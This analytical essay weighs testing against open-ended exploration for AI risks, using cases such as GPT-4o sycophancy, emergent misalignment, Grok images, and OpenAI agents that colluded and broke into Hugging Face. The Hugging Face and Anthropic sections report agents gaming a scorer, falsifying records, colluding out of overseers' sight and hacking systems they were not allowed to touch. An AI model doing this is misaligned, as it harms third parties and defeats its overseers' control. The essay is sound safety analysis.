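| Claude models break into three organisations, from April 2026 | Yes, in outline | Yes, by most developers | Anthropic, in old logs | Stolen credentials and data |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, but not on this scale or in this form | Yes | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Stolen credentials and data |

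### Flattery that some testers noticed

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, the chatbot had threatened several users and declared its love for a New York Times columnist. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model and that it had not fully envisioned people using a search tool for social entertainment. The company limited conversations to five turns.

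Two years later OpenAI had a much larger testing programme, but its users still found a problem its tests had missed. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

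OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a model that flattered users too much. During training, OpenAI had added a reward for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at Anthropic had already measured sycophancy in five AI assistants in 2023.

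The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list earlier that month, but keeping it would probably not have helped. Persuasion tests measure how well a model changes people's minds, and this model's problem was that it agreed with people too readily.

OpenAI had a modest form of exploration. Experienced staff talked freely with each new model in what they called "vibe checks", and some reported that this one felt slightly off. Managers weighed those impressions against the good test results and released the model, a decision that OpenAI later called wrong. It promised that such judgements could block future launches. The unstructured testing picked up something that the fixed tests had missed, which is good evidence for exploration. But more explorers would have achieved little as long as managers overruled them because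 of good test scores.

### Emotional dependence, deaths and lawsuits

OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had already suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. OpenAI had also written in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o that users might come to rely on the model emotionally.

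According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI then studied its users' emotional attachment for the first time. Its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. They were surprised to find that talking to the model by voice made no difference, and that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were those who used it most. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Still, the research was real exploration by a developer, and its finding could have changed decisions. OpenAI had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process when it released the sycophantic model.

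OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, fourteen months after describing the risk in print. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in distress even without ChatGPT.

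No one knows how many users planning suicide ChatGPT harms or helps. If its answers led to one extra death for every 100,000 weekly cases of suicidal planning, they would cause about 600 deaths a year; preventing deaths at the same rate would save as many lives. OpenAI's governance framework and California's law count a single incident as severe starting at 50 deaths. Neither would count the 600 deaths as severe, because they would be spread over hundreds of separate conversations.

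Lawsuits may provide some evidence. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. Dozens of private suits had already been filed (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan how to kill him (*From murders to suicides*, Hindustan Times, 2026). These are allegations, and there is less independent evidence than the number of suits suggests, because the eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

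OpenAI replies that its protections for young users are among the best in the industry and that no system can be perfect. It had already conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes misbehaved in sensitive situations and needed stronger safeguards for long conversations. In 2023, Microsoft had reported trouble with long conversations.

### Hostility learned from flawed code

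Emergent misalignment is the best example of a result experts did not expect. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported it in February 2025 in a paper of that name. They came across it while studying whether models can describe their own learned habits.

Researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning hostile to people, deceptive or dangerous. They included claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

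Two comparisons help explain the effect. A model trained on secure code behaved normally. So did a model trained on the same flawed code after the researchers changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to make a model hostile. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was secretly harming the person it was supposed to help.

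Before publishing, the team also measured how surprising this was by showing AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asking how expected each was. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is better evidence than most claims of surprise, because the researchers did not have the benefit of hindsight.

Emergent misalignment has caused no known harm outside experiments, and OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. But it may matter in practice, because in November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported a similar effect in training environments the company had actually used. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time.

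Betley's team found an unforeseen mechanism, but the harm it might lead to, an AI system turning against people, is one of the oldest fears about the technology. No list of capabilities would have led anyone to the experiment, and people testing a finished model's skill in biology or hacking would have had little reason to try it.

### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people to remove their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. X first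 limited the feature to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

The danger of AI-generated sexual images was well known. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had documented AI-made images of child sexual abuse in 2023. In August 2025 a reporter at The Verge found that xAI's own video generator produced topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. xAI's safety framework covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not this misuse, although the company's rules for users prohibited sexual images of children.

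A search for unknown risks would have added almost nothing here, because reporters and charities had already published what xAI needed to act on. The episode therefore doesn't support exploration, though it does count against the view that companies can safely leave unlisted harms to ordinary product teams.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research network without being instructed to. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

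*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a six-day investigation on OpenAI's premises by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

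OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. Many tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not lead to the hidden text, and agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on the evening of 8 July one of these agents left a request for help in a software store that the others could reach, and other agents replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

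Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct text for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the text. Hundreds of agents joined projects to deceive the scorer. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so the group could learn from the results.

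The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents seem to have been looking more for clues about how the scorer worked than for answers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, despite recognising that it was outside their task and unethical. They thought it would help the group cheat, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. A few declined. The agents were also mistaken about the scorer, which checked only the text, so they could have had a perfect score without attacking anyone.

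OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that many of them kept going after they had the answer because they were worried about the scorer. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they had also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. By the severity standards in OpenAI's frameworks, this was a small event.

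The investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The agents they were investigating included copies of that model, and they could not rule out that it misled them about those agents. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

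### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had written about the risk of AI takeover for years. She later listed five things that she had got wrong before she saw the evidence:

- She expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or one agent with helpers, and found 1,200 that had organised themselves.
- She thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and found several active channels of communication.
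- She assumed that the agents were stealing answers, when most wanted to learn how to undermine the scorer.
- She did not expect agents to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, or to press others to do so.
- She had not previously seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up misbehaviour. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, though the ones that the investigators found were small experiments meant for fooling the scorer.

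Some of these errors only reflect how little OpenAI had disclosed at first. The others concern how agents behave, and they are more informative because Cotra was already worried about AI systems escaping control but was still wrong about the scale, the cooperation and the motive. In August 2026, she forecast that agents could within about six months be capable of setting up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, though the agents in July made little effort to hide from people.

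### Why both sides can claim the case

People who favour concentrating on known threats can point out that cyberattack and autonomy had been on OpenAI's list since 2023. The elements were also familiar, since OpenAI had reported in September 2024 that its o1 model got around a broken hacking task through a fault in the test system, and researchers had written about AI agents colluding. The main remedies since July have been stronger isolation, closer monitoring and training agents to stop when a task is impossible. A team working on listed threats could have proposed all of these.

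Advocates of exploration can reply that the list did not prepare OpenAI for what happened. The loss-of-control tiers OpenAI published in May 2026 describe what a single model can do, such as evading monitoring, and do not cover groups of agents. The 2025 framework OpenAI was following required safeguards during development only once a model reached the "Critical" level, so it was mainly a plan for dangerous releases. This danger arose before release, during the deep testing itself, for which OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure how well the agents could hack.

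OpenAI also had early warnings. Agents were leaving each other messages during training in May, and late that month an internal team noticed the messages and the agents' forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased an earlier message board, and resumed testing. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the messages or understand what they meant, an example of what the European Environment Agency calls institutional ignorance. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, six days before an alert at OpenAI led it to investigate.

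OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic because it was made in hindsight, but the company already had monitors for many training runs and had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI says monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

On balance, the incident supports exploring within listed categories more than searching for new ones. A small team that read agents' logs for anything odd and had the authority to stop a run would have had a good chance of preventing it. The allocation model gives a larger share of the budget to exploration that also reduces harm from listed threats in this way.

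### What other companies found when they looked

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic found the incidents after two days of searching. By the end of July it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

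The causes were different. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company left them connected, so the models mostly assumed that real targets were part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that a target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That seems fair for most of the runs, but less so for the older model's. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) says that Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

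Anthropic had held the evidence for up to three months, but found it within days once someone else's accident prompted it to look specifically for unauthorised internet access. An open-ended search of the same logs in May might have found the first intrusions, but the searchers might not have asked the right question.

OpenAI had a more encouraging experience with another model, built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

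### Where the surprises fell

Many of the surprises fell outside the lists and did limited damage. The most serious one, the Hugging Face attack, fell inside them, if "serious" refers to what an incident suggests about the future. It was the most alarming because more capable agents behaving in the same way could do far more damage. Emotional dependence, which fell outside the lists, may well have done more harm so far, since nobody is known to have died because of the Hugging Face attack.

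The first half of the summary is also true partly because developers list only threats they think could be catastrophic, so lesser harms will nearly always fall outside their lists. Hacking incidents were discovered partly because companies run hundreds of thousands of hacking tests. No company runs comparable tests for gradual disempowerment, so an early sign of it would be easier to miss.

Choosing cases because they were surprising also leaves out harms that happened as predicted. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attacks were serious, and close to what the people who put cyberattacks on the lists of severe threats had expected.

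All seven cases in the table involved kinds of harm that people had already imagined. Emergent misalignment was the closest to an exception, but only its mechanism was new. Sycophancy, emotional dependence and sexualised images were unlisted risks, but people had described them in print. The record so far supports acting on published warnings and watching for odd behaviour within known categories more than it supports searching for dangers nobody has thought of. However, it is weak evidence against unimagined risks, because such a risk might take decades to notice, as the damage from CFCs did.

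The four years since ChatGPT's release are also too short to show where AI catastrophes will come from. If AI caused a catastrophe once every twenty years on average, the chance of seeing none in four years would be 82%. Even the first catastrophe would be only weak evidence about the source of later ones. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that listed threats cause 90% of AI catastrophes or only 50%. If the first catastrophe came from a listed threat, that person should raise their probability for the 90% figure from 50% to only 64%.

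## What more testing and more searching yield

The allocation model depends on how fast deep testing and exploration each reduce harm, and nobody has measured either rate. But AI companies and outside researchers have published a fair amount about what their tests and searches cost, what they found, and which decisions changed as a result.

### When a test stops giving a clear answer

The easiest way to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is to ask it difficult questions. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't answer a virologist's questions is unlikely to replace one. By early 2025, models were scoring too well for the test to offer that reassurance. In a post on the lessons of a large biology trial, METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

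An evaluation is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum, or so far above experts, that the results no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a certain knowledge test 99% of the time. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability of danger to 71%, and a fail cuts it to 0.3%. If 95% of harmless models pass a few years later, a pass raises the probability only from 20% to 21%. Adding questions of the same difficulty would not help, but a harder test would help until models pass that as well.

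Saturated benchmarks can also hide a real improvement. In early comparisons of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scores on many of the hacking benchmarks were close to the maximum. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, these benchmarks helped to obscure how much better Mythos Preview was at turning software flaws into working attacks. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability.

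Passing a knowledge test doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because causing harm also requires someone to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, do the physical work and recover when it fails. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested part of this with 20 decisions from real laboratory records. An AI agent received the evidence the scientists had at the time and had to commit to the next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) raises a similar concern about benchmarks built from the charts and images that scientists select for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work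 involves failed experiments and conflicting observations.

### What controlled trials found

A trial with human participants tests more of the steps between a model's answer and actual harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in biology, which took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

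Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They received training only in safety and in how to use AI models. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

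The result surprised most of the experts who had made predictions. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. METR reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk.

They should not have lowered them very far. So few people finished in either group that the data are compatible with AI having more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three-quarters. The trial would have needed at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. More precise testing quickly gets expensive, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many participants.

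A study of biology tasks done on a computer had a very different outcome. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve with or without AI, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. Only ten people did most of the written tests, and everyone knew which group they were in, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

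One explanation for why AI helps so much on a screen and so little in a laboratory is that novices lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If that was what stopped them, better models might not change much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial in November 2026 and found another cause. The AI models had often given wrong advice about what plan to follow. In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly and only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate may have been as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in that advice.

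Jia, Bostock and Mak add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, while diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years of experience. Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create some of the benchmarks in question, so it isn't neutral. Still, the recount is specific enough for others to check. It suggests that the trial's results reflected the quality of mid-2025 models as much as a permanent limit on how much AI can help a novice.

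The British government's AI Security Institute commissioned a similar trial in cybersecurity. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of hacking exercises in which half of the 157 participants had access to AI. The effect of AI on completing whole attacks was mostly not statistically significant. Completion rates for the easiest attack were 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants, but almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

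The result of a careful trial can be correct but come too late, after the question has changed. RAND published its result in May 2026, the month after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but the trial had used models from 2025. It also measured how much AI helps a person, and two months after publication OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no person directing them.

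The Active Site trial had the same difficulty. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while the participants were in the laboratory. The cost was not unusual, since METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Finding staff who can run such a trial is harder than finding the money. METR's post proposes using the quicker benchmarks at each model release and running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the benchmarks can be trusted. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once the weights are public.

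Researchers would probably learn more per dollar from a second trial than from the first. They now know roughly how well novices do without AI, most of the set-up costs are fixed, and the 2026 models are different enough that the first result may not hold for them. A third trial on the same models would add much less. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons might be more valuable than either, but METR expects them to be much harder to run.

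### Three decisions that testing changed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, including filters against biological weapons requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues name Anthropic's own novice trials as one factor in that decision. In those trials, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not established that it was.

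The quick and rather small trials were enough for Anthropic to act on. If it had already had the more in-depth Active Site result, which came from models of the same period, someone in the company could have argued for waiting. But that result did not rule out a doubling of the success rate either, so a company that acts whenever it can't exclude the danger would probably have acted anyway.

The evidence was much less ambiguous for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the model's technical report, lists a perfect score on Cybench, a standard hacking benchmark. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. On a harder Anthropic test, which required models to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic decided against general release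 and gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

Depth mattered here because the test had to be hard enough to show the jump. Once Anthropic had that result, more testing would probably not have changed the decision. Anthropic's main safety policy did not require the restriction, since it has no threshold for hacking. The testing was useful even without an if-then commitment because the managers were willing to act on it.

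In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision concerned how the model behaved more than what it could do. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, deceived more than earlier models and was more willing to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

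OpenAI's public explanation gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. The phrase "didn't quite" suggests a narrow failure, in which case further tests could have led to either result. The tests might have been more useful for finding out why the model had become more deceptive, which OpenAI needed to know before it trained a successor.

More of the same testing would probably have changed nothing in two of these three cases and might have changed the third. But the tests raised an alarm in all three, so these cases are a poor sample for judging the value of deeper testing. An extra month of testing is most likely to change a decision when a model has narrowly passed, as with Anthropic's uncertain verdict on Mythos 5 and novel weapons. If a deeper evaluation would have reversed such a verdict, nobody outside the company would know.

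Each of the three decisions also concerned a danger that most developers already listed. None began with an open-ended search.

### What open-ended methods have found

OpenAI has asked outsiders to attack its models before release since 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, put discovering novel risks first among the four purposes of this work. In exploratory campaigns, testers get open-ended instructions. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 testers who spoke 45 languages between them. They found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked.

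That is OpenAI's leading example of a novel risk. The testers had found a new pathway that might lead to fraud by voice cloning, a harm that was already well known.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, SaferAI's Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give an example of a new pathway to harm that open-ended red teaming could reveal. A model that can read very long documents might help with biological weapons by using material a user supplies, even if its training left that knowledge out. Developers who had considered only what a model learned in training would have to revise their threat model.

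Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates much of the searching. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One AI model then plays the user and simulates the tools, probing the model under test over many turns, and another scores the transcripts for worrying behaviour so that people can read the worst ones. Testing a new idea takes only minutes of a researcher's time. In a pilot on 14 models with 111 starting instructions, Anthropic found deception, attempts to escape oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Some models also tried to report harmless conduct to outsiders as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in sweets.

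Petri explores within limits that people set. Researchers write its instructions to investigate something they already suspect, and its scorer rates transcripts against a fixed list of behaviours. A behaviour that isn't on the list could appear in a transcript, get a low score and go unread.

Records of real use have no such starting instructions. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in December 2024, summarises conversations with identifying details removed and groups similar ones for analysts to examine. It costs well under a cent per conversation. It exposed, for example, a network of accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. Each conversation looked innocent, and the network was visible only in the pattern across accounts.

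The table sorts the ten findings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave as examples when describing these methods. The last column is a matter of judgement.

| Method | Finding | Was the harm already known? | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers, DALL·E | Indirect wording gets sexual images past the safeguards | Yes | A pathway |
| Outside testers, DALL·E 3 | Images that could mislead people | Yes | An instance |
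| Outside testers, DALL·E 3 | Attacks that produce sexual images | Yes | An instance |
| Outside testers, DALL·E 3 | Images of self-harm | Yes | An instance |
| Outside testers, GPT-4o | Model imitates the user's voice | Yes, as voice fraud | A pathway |
| Petri | Deception | Yes | An instance |
| Petri | Attempts to escape oversight | Yes | An instance |
| Petri | Cooperation with harmful requests | Yes | An instance |
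| Petri | Reporting harmless acts as wrongdoing | Yes, from earlier tests of Claude | An instance |
| Clio | Network of accounts producing spam | Yes | An instance |

Of the ten examples OpenAI and Anthropic chose, eight were new instances of known risks, two were new pathways, and none was a new kind of harm. A company promoting a search tool would presumably mention a new kind of harm if it had found one, but ten is a small number. Even if 26% of all findings were new kinds of harm, a random sample of ten would contain none about one time in twenty.

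Public competitions produce far more findings. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in one competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models over twelve days and got past the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or about once in 36 attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, has paid a little over $1 million in prizes for its 19 competitions since 2024. That is roughly half the price of the Active Site trial, though it excludes staff and computing costs. The company counts successful attacks, not kinds of risk, so nobody can tell from its totals whether the later successes revealed anything new.

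### The odds that the next finding is new

Searchers can apply the Good–Turing method to their own findings. If 40 of their 500 findings so far are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next finding is of a new kind is about 40 in 500, or 8%. This is because each of those 40 would have counted as new if it had arrived last.

If another 20 kinds appear exactly twice, the margin of error on that 8% is about 3.5 percentage points. The same two counts can be used to estimate the minimum number of kinds still undiscovered. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao divides the square of the number of kinds seen once by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 40² / (2 × 20) = 40, so at least 40 kinds probably remain undiscovered.

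A manager could use these figures to set a budget. If each finding costs $500 to produce and check, and 8% of findings are of a new kind, each new kind costs about $6,250. When the rate has fallen to 1%, each costs $50,000. This partly answers the complaint that an open search has no natural end, because the manager can stop when new kinds become too expensive. No AI developer appears to publish the counts an outsider would need for this calculation.

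Software testing gives some idea of how fast the rate of discovery falls. In *fuzzing*, one program feeds another semi-random inputs until something breaks. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk, in *Fuzzing* (2020), analysed more than four years' worth of processor time spent on nearly 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines can find the same flaws in half the time, but each additional flaw found in the same time may require doubling the number of machines. At that rate, ten times as many machines would find about three more flaws in a day, and finding ten more would take about a thousand times as many machines.

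Testing has diminishing returns because flaws vary enormously in how easy they are to trigger. One input in a thousand may expose an easy flaw, and one in a billion a hard one. Once the tester has found all the flaws in one band of difficulty, most further testing finds the same flaws again. Cotton-Barratt expected these logarithmic returns for research of unknown difficulty, and they imply that the first part of an exploration budget is worth much more than the last.

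The curve describes one method repeated without change. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a similar weakness in automated attackers of AI models, which tend to repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work. OpenAI addressed this by rewarding the attacking model during training for differing from its past attempts as well as for succeeding. The curve also stops applying when a different searcher takes over.

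In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* (2017), Thomas Maillart and three colleagues studied bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. With each flaw a researcher found in a company's software, their chance of finding another there dropped so quickly that higher rewards could hardly make up for it. It was better for researchers to move to newly launched programmes and for companies to attract more researchers.

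Several people searching briefly can make more discoveries than one person searching for the same total time. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone who examines a model has an 80% chance of a discovery in the first week, 40% in the second and 20% in the third. One person searching for three weeks would make 1.4 discoveries on average, while three people searching for a week each would make 2.4, minus any duplicates. For an AI developer, this favours short stints by outsiders from different fields over a permanent team that grows every year.

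Newcomers can easily try a finished chatbot, but few people could see the internal records that held the messages OpenAI's agents left for one another before the Hugging Face attack. A developer that wants new people to search where the most worrying behaviour is likely to occur has to give outsiders access to its systems or rotate its own staff through the work.

### What counting discoveries leaves out

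As with AI incidents, these statistics depend on how finely people divide findings into kinds, and they count every kind equally. A search that revealed thirty new ways for a chatbot to be rude would score better than one that revealed a single way for agents to disable their monitoring. Analysts could weight each kind by its likely severity, but they would have little basis for weighting a kind unlike any seen before.

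The method also assumes that the next finding comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A fuzzer can run for months on one version of a program, but an AI developer may replace its model after a few weeks, and the new model will have lost some of the old faults and acquired others. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of red teaming, which captures the risks at one moment. Each release therefore returns the searchers to the early part of the curve, where new faults take little effort to find. This is a reason to search briefly after each release and to distrust a low rate of new findings measured on an earlier model.

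People who favour deep testing object more broadly that its purpose was never to discover things. Managers use trials to decide whether to release a model, and engineers use attacks on the safeguards to learn what to repair. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 77% chance of at least one success. Cutting the rate to 0.3% would reduce that to 14%. Engineers could achieve this without discovering any new kind of attack and still avert more harm than a search that discovered dozens.

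The objection is right, and it also applies to deep testing. Tests of listed threats have to change decisions or improve safeguards to justify the effort, and some do neither. In its account of the Active Site trial, METR mentions revised risk estimates but no change to a release. The trial wasn't a waste, because a later one will need its baseline, but its value so far is about as speculative as that of a good exploratory finding.

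Exploration has influenced decisions less than deep testing has, and it has mostly led to repairs. After testers found the indirect wording that got past DALL·E's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them before release. After GPT-4o imitated users' voices, OpenAI built safeguards to keep it to its preset voices and released it. But few exploratory teams have had the power to stop a launch. For example, the staff who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o could not stop its release. The record therefore partly reflects how companies treat such findings.

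Exploration also gets little credit for what it contributes to later tests. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns human testers' prompts into automated evaluations. For DALL·E 3, the company had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. For GPT-4o, the voice that surprised the testers led to an automated check for any deviation from the approved voices. OpenAI can rerun such a check on later models with little effort, and every problem it catches will look like a success for routine testing.
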